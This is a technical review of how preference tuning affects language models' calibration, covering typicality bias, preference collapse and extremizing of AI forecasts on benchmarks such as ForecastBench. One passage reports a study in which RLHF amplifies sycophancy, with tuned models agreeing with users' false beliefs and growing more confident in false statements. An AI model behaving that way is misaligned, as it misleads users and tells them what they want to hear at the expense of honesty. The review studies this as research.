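This is good evidence that helpfulness ratings correlate with typicality, but it doesn't show that typicality causes higher ratings. Clear, well-organized writing may be both more probable and more helpful, and matching responses on correctness doesn't control for clarity or organization. To the extent that these qualities explain the correlation, α measures real quality.

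Zhang and colleagues also tested five base models on four more preference datasets. The base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The pairs were not matched on correctness, so the more typical response may have been right more often. GPT-4 made the judgements in one of the datasets, so that result isn't evidence about people.

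Reward models may add a bias of their own. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether they give higher scores to text to which a particular language model assigns unusually high probability compared with other models. It implicates the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which are also heavily represented in widely used preference data. This suggests that reward models learn to recognize familiar styles. A developer who tunes a Llama model with such a reward model could therefore reward it for writing text that is already typical of Llama, even if the raters had no preference for typical text.

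### The size of the push

Putting the typicality term into the formula for the optimum gives

tuned probability ∝ reference probability × exp((true usefulness + α log(reference probability)) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Since exp((α/β) × log p) is p raised to the power α/β, this simplifies to

tuned probability ∝ (reference probability)^γ × exp(true usefulness / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

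When several answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, and tuning raises the reference probabilities to the power γ. This is temperature scaling with a temperature of 1/γ, so a positive α has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

For a question with two possible answers, dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

tuned log-odds = γ × reference log-odds + (difference in true usefulness) / β

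This has the same form as Platt scaling, with the slope γ as the extremizing factor and the last term as the shift. Forecasters fit both numbers to past outcomes, usually with one shift for all questions. In preference tuning, nobody fits the slope, and the shift varies from question to question.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, ran experiments with β at 1, 0.5 and 0.1. With α at 0.57 and two equally useful answers, those settings would have these effects:

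| β | γ | 55% becomes | 70% becomes | 90% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | 58% | 79% | 96.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.14 | 61% | 86% | 99.1% |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 79% | 99.7% | over 99.99% |

With β = 1, preference tuning's outward push on probabilities is slightly weaker than the factor of √3 that some forecasters use. With β = 0.1, it is about twice as strong as the factor of 3.4 that suited an average of forecasts from 500 people.

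These figures are only illustrative. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For two 100-token responses, the difference in the total is 100 times the difference in the average, so the α in the formula would be about 0.0057, and γ would be only 1.06 even with β = 0.1. A γ this close to 1 can still matter for long responses, because their probabilities often differ by many orders of magnitude. For a one-token answer such as "yes", the average and the total are the same, but the estimate comes from longer responses and may not hold for single words. The meaning of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

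Statisticians who extremize a crowd's forecasts fit the extremizing factor to past outcomes or derive it from assumptions about how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. In preference tuning, the size of the push depends on α, which reflects what raters like, and β, which developers use to keep the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model. Neither depends on how often the model's answers are right or on how much information its sources share. A developer who lowers β to get more helpful answers makes the probabilities more extreme, even if the model has learned nothing new about the questions. And as long as α is positive, γ is above 1, so typicality bias can't correct a reference model that is already overconfident.

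### The shift that varies by question

The shift can change which answer the model favors, which extremizing cannot do. Suppose the reference model gives "yes" a probability of 30%, β is 0.5 and γ is 2.14. If both answers are equally useful, tuning lowers "yes" to 14%. But if "yes" earns one more unit of reward than "no", which corresponds to 73% of raters preferring it, the shift adds 2 to the log-odds and "yes" rises to 55%.

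This might happen with flattery. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the same formula to study models that agree with a user's false belief. The reward gap between agreeing with the user and correcting them depends on the prompt. Where agreement earns more, after a suitable weighting towards the highest rewards, tuning makes the model agree more often. The change is largest when the reference model is unsure and almost disappears when it is nearly certain. In their experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common, and every configuration considered showed a drift in behaviour. The same model could therefore become more confident in a false statement when the user believes it and less confident when the user doesn't.

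Rewards can also favour answers that sound certain. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that adding a confidence score to an answer easily sways reward models, and proposed this as a cause of overconfidence after RLHF. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave average scores of 4.03 to plain answers, 0.82 to answers with phrases that express certainty, and −1.86 to hedged ones. If a developer used those scores with β = 1, tuning would multiply the odds of a plain answer over a hedged one by about 360. But adding words of certainty also lowered the scores, so they don't simply reward confidence. People in the same study relied on plain answers 86% of the time, on answers that expressed certainty 89%, and on hedged ones only 10%.

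These preferences affect how an answer is worded, and adjusting the temperature may not change that. *Relying on the Unreliable* raised the temperature to its maximum and found that models still favored expressions of certainty over expressions of doubt.

### Preference collapse

A tuned model can favour the preferred answer more strongly than the raters did, even without typicality bias. Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, and the reference model recommends apples 80% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly and β is 1. The reference odds are 4 to 1 and the raters' odds are 7 to 3. Tuning multiplies them, giving odds of 28 to 3, so the tuned model recommends apples about 90% of the time.

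Xiao and colleagues illustrate what they call algorithmic bias with the same change, from a 70–30 split among people to 90–10 in a model. They use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where the model almost ignores the minority's preference. The bias comes from the reference model, whose own leanings carry over into the tuned model. With β = 1, the tuned model matches the raters only if the reference model was evenly split. A smaller β reduces the reference model's relative influence but exaggerates the raters' preferences. With β = 0.1 and an evenly split reference model, a 70% preference becomes 99.98%.

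The reference model's probabilities can also outweigh the raters' preferences. If the reference model gives 99% to an answer that only 30% of raters prefer, tuning with β = 1 leaves that answer at 98%. Xiao and colleagues found that such lopsided starting points are common. They generated pairs of responses with Llama 2 7B and a smaller model, OPT 1.3B, and found that each model's probability was usually split close to 0–100 between the two responses, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. They suggest that length may explain this. A response's probability shrinks with every token, so responses of different lengths can have very different probabilities. If so, much of the imbalance is unrelated to which answer the model would rate as better.

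They also changed the penalty so that the optimum would match the raters' preferences. This reduced the gap between the tuned model and the reward model by 29% for Llama 2 and 41% for OPT. The improvement supports their diagnosis, although more than half of the gap remained.

Matching raters' preferences is a different goal from calibration. If a base model gives an answer 80% probability and such answers are right 80% of the time, a calibrated tuned model should keep that probability, whatever share of raters liked the answer. Xiao and colleagues treat the reference model's influence as the problem, but for factual questions the reference model may be the best-calibrated part of the formula. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) observe that preference collapse carries over to questions with right answers, where it appears as overconfidence,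 and they use further fine-tuning to reduce it.

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) comes closer to the calibration argument. It starts from an ideal model whose responses have the same distribution as human ones. Reweighting those responses either toward or against human preferences moves the model away from the human distribution. In experiments that used only human-written responses, stronger weighting improved the model's fit to preferences but made it worse at predicting what people had written. By the same logic, moving a calibrated forecaster's forecast in either direction worsens its expected score.

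### Accurate rewards can sharpen too

Better raters might not prevent sharpening, because it can occur even if raters have no preference for typical text and always recognize the right answer.

Suppose a model can't tell apart the yes-or-no questions in a large group. It gives "yes" a probability of 70% on each one, and "yes" is right 70% of the time, so the model is calibrated. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, "yes" earns 0.7 on average and "no" earns 0.3. Because the model can't distinguish the questions, it can only respond to these averages, and the formula adds 0.4/β to the log-odds of "yes". The probability of "yes" rises to 78% with β = 1 and to 99% with β = 0.1.

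The push is larger where the model was more confident. It is 0.1/β for a group at 55% and 0.8/β for a group at 90%. For probabilities fairly close to 50%, the result is roughly the same as extremizing by a factor of 1 + 1/(2β).

For the raters, this is an improvement. A model that answers "yes" 70% of the time is right on 58% of the questions, while one that always answers "yes" is right on 70%. Most users who want a single answer would prefer the second model, but its answer probability no longer shows how likely the answer is to be right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a similar incentive in benchmarks, which mostly give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer and so reward confident guessing.

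This is perhaps the most robust version of the argument, since it doesn't depend on the estimate of α. It also suggests that the probabilities sharpen partly because the model's output distribution is being used for a new purpose. Pretraining rewards the model for matching frequencies, and preference tuning then rewards it for choosing well.

### How well the formula fits real models

The formula describes the optimum of training, but real training may stop well short of it. According to Shapira and colleagues, common training algorithms approximate the optimum if they run nearly to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. Developers often stop early to keep the model from exploiting the reward model, which leaves the tuned model somewhere between the reference model and the optimum. So α and β alone aren't enough to calculate how overconfident a particular model will be.

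Kadavath and colleagues' temperature of 2.5 provides a rough check. If typicality bias caused all of the sharpening, γ would be 2.5 and, with α at 0.57, β would be 0.38. That is within the range that Xiao and colleagues tested, but with so few constraints, many other values would have looked equally plausible. One temperature worked on three evaluations, which is more informative because it suggests that differences in reward between questions mattered little there. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) later found more variation. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, they predict a separate temperature for each token because the change in calibration after RLHF varies. Their method improved calibration by 10 to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

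A more serious difficulty is that the formula applies to pieces of text, while calibration usually concerns answers or events. These are equivalent when each answer is a single token, but can differ when an answer has several wordings. Suppose a base model gives one wrong answer 30% and divides the other 70% between three wordings of the right answer, at 25%, 25% and 20%. Raising these probabilities to the power 2.14 and rescaling lowers the total for the right answer from 70% to 64%. With a power of 6.7 it falls to 40%, and the wrong answer becomes more likely. Extremizing the right answer's total probability of 70% would always raise it.

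Much of the evidence for typicality bias also comes from tasks where the model has no belief to sharpen. When Zhang and colleagues asked a tuned model five times for a joke about cars, it gave the same one about a fork in the road each time. This shows a loss of variety, but a joke can't be true or false. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the right probability is known. Models told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can repeat the figure correctly, but the probabilities they use to choose "heads" or "tails" don't match it. A model can therefore state a probability accurately even when its output distribution is distorted.

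### Tuning as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues interpret the same formula more favourably, as a Bayesian update. A Bayesian update multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the strength of the new evidence for it, then rescales the results to sum to one. The formula for the tuned model has the same structure, with the reference model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. The KL penalty makes this interpretation possible. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, restates the idea as conditioning a base model on evidence about what people prefer.

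If this is right, a tuned model that moves from 70% to 95% may have learned something and isn't necessarily overconfident. Moving that far takes evidence that favours "yes" by about 8 to 1, which a large enough reward difference supplies. With β = 1, 89% of raters would have to prefer "yes", but with β = 0.1, 55% is enough. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 has the same effect as counting the raters' judgement ten times, as if ten independent groups had reached the same conclusion. People make the same mistake when they extremize a crowd's forecasts without allowing for overlap in the forecasters' evidence.

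Typicality bias causes a second kind of double counting. If raters reward an answer because it is typical, part of the reward treated as new evidence is information the reference model already had. The reference log-odds enter the formula once as the prior and again, with weight α/β, through the reward, so γ equals 1 + α/β. An ideal Bayesian would remove this repetition before updating.

In this interpretation, the reward reflects which answers people prefer, so the updated distribution describes the text to expect from a writer who pleases the raters. The reward is evidence about events only to the extent that raters know or check whether the answers are true. Raters also often disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite studies in which pairs of raters agreed 68% and 72% of the time, and raters agreed with researchers 63% and 77% of the time. They also acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers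 little guidance on choosing settings such as β, which determines how strongly the model updates.

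## The view that tuned models hedge and need extremizing

One team that builds forecasting systems found that its model stated probabilities too close to 50%, and that pushing them outward improved the forecasts. If preference tuning sharpens probabilities, forecasts from tuned models should instead need pulling back towards the base rate. The disagreement arises partly because the argument for sharpening concerns answer probabilities, while these forecasts are stated probabilities. That difference can't fully explain the disagreement, because other studies have found stated probabilities that are too extreme.

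### The AIA Forecaster

Bridgewater described its AIA Forecaster in November 2025. Alur and colleagues built it mainly on o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Ten copies of the model work on each question separately. Each searches the news, runs further searches based on what it finds, and gives a probability. Another copy, the supervisor, then identifies where the ten disagree and searches for facts that would settle the disagreements. If the supervisor reports high confidence in its revised forecast, the system uses that forecast. Otherwise, it uses the plain average of the ten. Finally, the system multiplies the log-odds by √3, the value that Neyman and Roughgarden's factor approaches for a large group of experts.

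The team tested this last step on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark with questions from prediction markets and from datasets such as economic statistics. The average of ten runs had a Brier score of 0.1140, and multiplying its log-odds by √3 lowered the score to 0.1076. The median forecast of a group of superforecasters scored 0.1110. The correction moved the system from slightly behind the superforecasters to slightly ahead, although the final difference could be due to chance.

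Most of the gain came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. A factor of 2.27, which turns 70% into 87%, did best on these questions. Alur and colleagues kept √3 because they didn't want to fit the factor to the benchmark. They also tried to reduce the hedging by changing the prompt, with little success.

### What the hedging looks like

Alur and colleagues describe a correction the size of moving a forecast from 60% to 85%. That would take an extremizing factor of about 4.3, much more than the 2.27 that worked best. The two passages of o3's reasoning they quote as examples show far smaller adjustments.

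One question is whether an index of US corporate bonds will have risen a month later. In the reasoning, the estimate starts from a base rate of about 61%, rises to 62%, and ends at 60% after a list of several risks, such as thin summer trading and the coming election. The other question is whether the swimmer César Cielo will still hold the world record for the 50-metre freestyle in a month. That estimate drops from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns, including a small risk from how Wikipedia updates its page.

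Undoing these adjustments would take factors of only about 1.2 and 1.1. The bond forecast also may not have been too cautious. If the index rises in 61% of months, 60% is almost exactly right, and the factor of √3 makes the forecast worse by raising it to 67%. The index did rise, but a single outcome can't show that 60% was too low.

The swimming forecast is a better example of needless caution, but errors like this barely affect the score. If the true chance was 99%, a forecast of 97% added only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score. Most of the improvement came from the middle of the range, where hedging matters more but is hardest to recognize. A forecast of 65% might be a hedge, or the model might have had little evidence.

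### Whether RLHF is the cause

Alur and colleagues say that the bias probably comes from RLHF, but this is a conjecture, because they didn't compare o3 with a base model or with a version from before preference tuning. The conjecture is also hard to test on o3, because training on tasks with checkable answers could have changed its stated probabilities too.

Extremizing also improves forecasts by people, who have not been trained with RLHF. When Alur and colleagues applied the same correction to the superforecasters, the best factor was 1.72, close to √3 (about 1.73). Each of these forecasts was the median of about eight people's answers, so extremizing most likely helped because the members knew different things, as is usual with crowds. RLHF could explain why o3's factor is larger, but the data don't determine the best value very precisely. Both factors come from the same few hundred questions,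 and going from 1.73 to 2.27 improved the AIA Forecaster's score only modestly.

Research on what preference tuning rewards is evidence against this view. If reward models favour answers that state high confidence, whether the answers are good or bad, as Leng and colleagues found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, a language model tuned with one should learn to write higher numbers. This applies more clearly to a model's confidence in its own answer than to its forecast of an event. Adding "I am 90% confident" makes an answer sound more certain, but a forecast of a 90% chance of rain is no more certain than a forecast of a 10% chance. Learning to write higher numbers might therefore push event forecasts towards "yes", and correcting that would require adding a constant to the log-odds rather than multiplying them by a factor.

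### How much of the effect comes from averaging

The improvement from 0.1140 to 0.1076 was for an average of ten runs, and averaging alone pulls forecasts inward. Suppose nine runs retrieve a decisive news article and forecast 95%, while the tenth misses it and forecasts 40%. The average is 89.5%, and returning it to 95% takes an extremizing factor of about 1.4. Alur and colleagues report that runs sometimes miss key information, but also that they rely on wrong base rates or produce outliers at random. Of these, only the differences in evidence are a reason to extremize the average.

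The published scores give a rough estimate of how much this matters. On average, a single run's Brier score exceeds the score of the ten-run mean by the variance of the runs around that mean. A single run scored 0.1182 and the mean scored 0.1140, so the variance was 0.0042. A run therefore typically lay about 6.5 percentage points from the mean.

Now take the case most favourable to extremizing, in which every run is calibrated and all of the scatter comes from real differences in evidence. The best simple correction then multiplies the mean's distance from the base rate by

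variance of a single run's forecasts / variance of the mean's forecasts

where both variances are taken across all the questions. If the base rate is 40%, a calibrated forecaster with a Brier score of 0.118 has forecasts with a variance of 0.24 − 0.118 = 0.122. The mean's variance is 0.0042 lower, or about 0.118, so the ratio is 1.04. Other plausible base rates give similar results.

A stretch of 4% is much too small to explain why a factor of 1.73 helped. The formula of Satopää and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. It gives a factor near √3 for ten forecasters if any two share about 53% of their evidence and each has only a small part of the total. Ten runs of the same model, with the same training and search engine, almost certainly share more than that, which calls for a smaller factor. So individual runs of o3 were probably underconfident on these questions, as Alur and colleagues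 claim, even if RLHF wasn't the reason. The main doubt is whether the gain from the factor was due to chance, since they tested the system's lead over other forecasters for statistical significance but not this gain.

Leaked information could also make a model look too cautious. The system forecast events that had already happened, and some search results revealed what came later. If a model's search results include the outcome but the model gives them only partial weight, its forecasts will look underconfident. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results leaked later information. Removing every forecast that their detector flagged changed the Brier score by only about 0.2%, so leaks probably played a small part.

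### Comparisons with prediction markets

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, also describe language models as cautious. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, uses questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts on future events. The price of a contract serves as the market's probability, and models receive these prices along with recent news. In a sample of 100 events, most models gave lower probabilities than the market did to the outcomes that occurred. Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, rarely came close to certainty even when the market did.

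This is hard to interpret when we look only at outcomes that occurred, because a calibrated forecaster who knows less will also give those outcomes lower probabilities. For example, a forecaster who always says 50% and one who says 90% half the time and 10% the other half can both be perfectly calibrated on the same events. For the events that occur, the first will have said 50% and the second 82% on average, even though the first isn't hedging.

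The models' calibration also gives little sign that they were too cautious. On the full set of 1,367 events, the market had an ECE of 0.069. All five models that Yang and colleagues feature had lower ECEs, from 0.041 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.067 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.042 and about the same Brier score as the market (0.184 against 0.187). ECE doesn't show whether the models erred towards caution or confidence, but their calibration errors were much smaller than one would expect if they needed extremizing by a factor of √3.

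The best-calibrated of the 23 models tested was o3, the model behind the AIA Forecaster. It often gave probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and those forecasts were almost always right. The market prices in the prompt surely helped, and so did the format, since events had about 53 possible outcomes on average and most of these would have been unlikely. Even so, o3 gave extreme probabilities when the evidence supported them, which would be surprising if tuning had taught it to stay near 50% regardless of the evidence.

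### The same correction on GPT-5.1

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, by a team that includes Alur, later tried the factor of √3 on a newer model, GPT-5.1 with web search. The paper is mainly about making forecasts of related events agree with each other, and uses the factor as one of several simple corrections for comparison. This time the correction worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542 on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026.

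GPT-5.1's prompt included a warning that the scoring would penalize overconfidence. If the warning had any effect, it should have made the forecasts more cautious and extremizing more useful, which makes the result more striking. But the paper doesn't test whether an increase this small could be due to chance. The increase also doesn't prove that GPT-5.1 was overconfident, because extremizing by a factor of √3 can overshoot even when the original forecasts are somewhat too cautious.

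This test also differed in applying the factor to one run per question. (An appendix calls the starting point an ensemble mean, but the score it gives is the single run's; the mean of ten runs scored 0.1417.) The same calculation as for o3 gives a variance between runs of 0.0100, so a single run typically lay about 10 points from the mean. This random scatter makes forecasts too extreme, because when one run gives 85% and the others average 75%, no extra evidence supports the higher number. Multiplying the log-odds magnifies the error.

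The paper's consistency checks show that extremizing was partly amplifying noise. The team asked GPT-5.1 for the probability of each event and, separately, for the probability that it wouldn't happen. The two should add up to 100%, but the sum was typically off by about 22 points. Extremizing increased the squared error by 61%, while averaging ten runs reduced it by 76%, so most of the inconsistency was random.

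Pulling the forecasts inward was slightly more accurate than leaving them unchanged. For each question, the team generated about six related ones, such as whether a candidate would win by at least 1% or by at least 5%. Moving each forecast part of the way towards its group's average lowered the Brier score to 0.1503. When the size of the move depended on how much the runs for that question disagreed, the score fell to 0.1492.

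These gains are weak evidence of overconfidence. The forecasts moved towards an average for related questions, not towards 50% or a base rate, so they may have benefited from information in the other forecasts. Moving every forecast towards zero also improved the score, to 0.1498, but that makes forecasts below 50% more extreme. This improvement suggests that GPT-5.1 leaned towards "yes". When the team moved the log-odds instead of the probabilities towards the group average, the score rose to 0.1552, which is worse than with extremizing.

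### Evidence that stated probabilities are too extreme

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) makes a more direct case for overconfidence. It tested five models on 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025. The prompt gave the question and the rules for resolving it, but no news. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" and give a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer was "yes". The prompt also told the models to be calibrated and explained what that meant.

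Nel reports very large calibration errors, including an ECE of 0.395 for GPT-5.2, but this figure seems to come from a mismatch between how the model answered the prompt and how its answers were scored. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once, so it was evidently reporting confidence in its own answer. A "no" with a confidence of 90 therefore meant a 10% chance of "yes", but it was scored as a 90% chance. This is clear from the breakdown by confidence level, where the answers counted as correct add up to 121, the number of questions that resolved "yes", although GPT-5.2 answered 196 correctly. DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B also gave numbers above 50 much more often than they answered "yes". This makes their Brier scores unreliable, along with Nel's conclusion that four of the five models did worse than the base rate.

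Nel also reports the average confidence that each model placed on the likelier side, which comes out the same whichever way the model read the instruction. Comparing it with accuracy gives a smaller but still substantial gap:

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
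| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

With 300 questions, chance could explain the gap for Claude Opus 4.5 but hardly the others. Extremizing would widen all of them.

Claude Opus 4.5 mostly followed the instruction, so its individual forecasts are informative. It gave 36 events less than a 10% chance, averaging 5%, and 19% of them happened. It gave 20 events at least a 90% chance, averaging 95%, and 70% of them happened. Judging from these two groups alone, its log-odds should have been multiplied by about 0.4, but the groups are small and the pattern is less regular for forecasts between 10% and 90%.

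Nel suggests that RLHF may be partly responsible for overconfidence, because raters may prefer answers that sound confident. Alur and colleagues attribute the opposite error, hedging, to the same training. Neither study compared a tuned model with its base model, so neither can show whether RLHF had an effect or in which direction.

### Forecasts of runaway growth

One forecasting study did include base models. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models to continue series of numbers, such as daily cases in an epidemic. Each model gave five percentiles, from the 10th (the value it gave the outcome a 10% chance of falling below) to the 90th, rather than a single probability. The study scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which amounts to adding up Brier scores for every possible threshold.

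Merrill and colleagues found that stronger models made worse long-range forecasts when growth accelerated and then ended abruptly. This happened in simulated epidemics, where a public-health measure eventually brought cases down, and in real data on Covid-19, measles, US house prices and hyperinflation. Stronger models recognized the accelerating growth sooner and raised their upper percentiles to follow it, so they were further off when it ended. In a control with linear growth and the same kind of crash, stronger models did better, as one would normally expect.

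Merrill and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters to separate the effects of size and post-training. They used 100 simulated epidemics and 100 linear series. Greater size and post-training each made the long-range epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them worse still. Post-training increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. Forecasts for linear series without a crash did not worsen in this way.

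This is better evidence about training than Alur and colleagues or Nel provide, and it counts against the idea that tuning mainly makes forecasters cautious. But the tuned Llama models had gone through several kinds of post-training, so preference tuning may not be the cause. The error also differs from the one that extremizing or anti-extremizing corrects. Across all the models tested, stronger ones gave ranges that were wider at the top, because the upper percentiles rose while the lower ones stayed put. In the larger Llama model, post-training also damaged the middle of the forecast, and stretching or shrinking a probability wouldn't repair a forecast that follows the wrong trend.

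A forecast's wording can be a poor guide to its numbers. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 1980s Brazilian prices, it wrote that hyperinflation might stabilize after a currency reform, but it still followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high. Alur and colleagues' swimming example has the same kind of caveat, but the number moved by one percentage point.

The result also depends on the scoring rule. Stronger models had better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions about the same simulated worlds. This was true even when Merrill and colleagues derived the yes-or-no probabilities from the percentile forecasts. A benchmark such as ForecastBench, which uses only yes-or-no questions, could therefore miss this failure.

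### What could reconcile the results

The simplest explanation is that the questions differ in difficulty. A model that is 80% confident in every answer is underconfident on a set where it gets 90% right and overconfident on one where it gets 65% right. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Extremizing helped on the questions where the original forecasts were most accurate, with a Brier score of 0.114. It hurt in the GPT-5.1 test, where the score was 0.152. The models looked clearly overconfident on Nel's questions, where they were right only 64% to 69% of the time and always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time. Alur and colleagues call ForecastBench relatively easy. Difficulty explains the results well, but the models and methods also changed from one study to the next.

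Access to news probably matters for the same reason, and Nel's models had none. Alur and colleagues' system gives the hedging view its best evidence, but it was far too confident on live prediction markets when it ran without search. On the 64 markets that closed within about two weeks, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, so moving all of the forecasts made without search part of the way to 50% would certainly have improved the score. The factor of √3, if the system applied it as usual, would have made the overconfidence worse. The sample is small, however, and on ForecastBench removing search raised the score only from 0.114 to 0.123.

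Averaging explains some of the difference between o3 and GPT-5.1. Alur and colleagues averaged ten runs before extremizing, and the averaging removed most of the random scatter, whereas the later test extremized single runs. But scatter of 10 points calls for only a modest correction. If the ten-run mean was calibrated, the best simple adjustment to a single GPT-5.1 run would have been to move it about 10% closer to the base rate. That is far too small to explain why one forecaster did best with a factor of 2.27 and the other got worse at 1.73. Extremizing the ten-run mean for GPT-5.1 would have made a closer comparison.

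The models may also differ. GPT-5.1 is newer than o3 and could have learned to state bolder forecasts, or the warning about overconfidence could have affected it unexpectedly. Nel gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 the same questions and prompt, and the gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 14.8 points for GPT-5.2. A factor that suits one tuned model may therefore be wrong for another, even on identical questions.

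The last possible explanation is the difference between the probability of an event and confidence in one's own answer. A forecaster who gives an event a 3% chance is 97% confident in the answer "no". Confidence in one's own answer can't sensibly fall below 50%, so random scatter around 50% raises average confidence. Suppose half of the events in a set of questions happen, and a model that knows nothing about them makes forecasts spread evenly between 40% and 60%. Its average forecast is 50%, which matches how often the events happen. But its average confidence in its own answers is 55%, and only half of those answers are right. A study that compares average confidence with accuracy will report 5 points of overconfidence, while someone reading the individual forecasts will see that they are all within 10 points of 50%.

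## The view that tuning changes what a model reports, not what it believes

The arguments about sharpening and hedging both start from a model's output, either the probabilities it gives to answers or the forecasts it writes. On a third view, this output is a poor guide to what the model has learned, because the tuned model still has well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right and tuning distorts only how the model reports it. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, call this a readout failure rather than a lack of knowledge.

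If this view is right, recalibrating a tuned model means finding a better way to infer its beliefs from the probabilities it reports. How hard that is depends on whether tuning distorts those probabilities in the same way for every question.

### Which distortions one curve can undo

Suppose a model gives four events the probabilities in the "before" column below, and then A and C happen while B and D don't.

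| Event | Happened? | Before tuning | Same factor for all | Shift varies by event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 80% | 97% | 60% |
| B | No | 70% | 89% | 86% |
| C | Yes | 40% | 27% | 20% |
| D | No | 20% | 3% | 40% |

Before tuning, the AUROC is 0.75, because only the pair of B and C is in the wrong order.

In the fourth column, tuning has multiplied all the log-odds by 2.5. The probabilities are much more extreme, but their order is the same and the AUROC is still 0.75. Multiplying the new log-odds by 0.4 restores the original forecasts exactly. Any strictly increasing curve applied to every forecast, including one with a constant shift, also preserves the order and the AUROC and can be reversed exactly. Someone with enough past forecasts and outcomes can estimate the curve and undo it.

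In the last column, tuning has added 1 to the log-odds of B and D and subtracted 1 from those of A and C. This could happen if the user expects B and D, and the reward favours agreement. The AUROC falls to 0.25. B is now at 86% and A at 60%, and no increasing curve can put A back above B, because it always maps the higher probability to the higher number. Undoing the damage would require knowing the shift for each event. Multiplying log-odds by a factor that varies between events can also change their order. For example, multiplying B's log-odds by 3 and leaving A's unchanged would raise B to 93%, above A's 80%.

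The two-answer formula for preference tuning allows both kinds of distortion, because its factor is the same for every question while its shift varies from question to question.

A curve can still repair the calibration in the second case, for example by replacing forecasts of 86% with 50% if they come true half the time. But the new forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones less well than the originals did, so their Brier score is worse. A curve with flat stretches also destroys information, because once 70% and 80% have both become 95%, they can no longer be told apart.

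The test is less clear for questions with more than two answers. Suppose a model gives the options on one question 50%, 49% and 1%, and on another gives one option 45% and five others 11% each. After tuning with a factor of 2.5 (a temperature of 0.4), its confidence in its top answer is 51% on the first question and 87% on the second. The model was more confident on the first question before tuning and is more confident on the second afterward, even though the temperature was the same for both. A lower AUROC on multiple-choice questions therefore doesn't prove that the distortion varied by question.

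### Confidence in the activations of forecasting models

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, looked for calibrated information inside Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model that its developer trained to forecast events. The training rewarded it for outcomes that a program can check, not for pleasing raters. The questions are open-ended, such as which court will hold a hearing. The model reads news articles, reasons, and gives an answer with the probability that it is right.

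The team trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether an answer is right. On 302 test questions with ten attempts each, the probe had an ECE of 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Answers with a stated probability of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at about 75% were right 44% of the time. Stated probabilities below 50% were nearly calibrated.

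However, the probe ranked the answers no better than the stated probabilities did (AUROC 0.756 versus 0.758). So this result doesn't show that the activations held extra information about which answers were right, and a single curve fitted to past stated probabilities could probably have done about as well. That curve would have to lower the high probabilities and leave the low ones unchanged, which an extremizing factor can't do. Sarfati and colleagues also seem to have chosen the probe's type and layer using results on the same test questions, which would make the probe look slightly better than it is.

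They found stronger evidence in two general-purpose models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, for which they chose the probes on separate questions:

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

In the GLM models, the activations held information that applying an increasing curve to the stated numbers could not recover. The result for GLM-4.7-Flash is less certain, because its reasoning often contained a draft of the answer, which the probe could use. Without those cases, the gain in AUROC was 0.055, which could be due to chance. The gain for GLM-4.5-Air persisted in a similar check.

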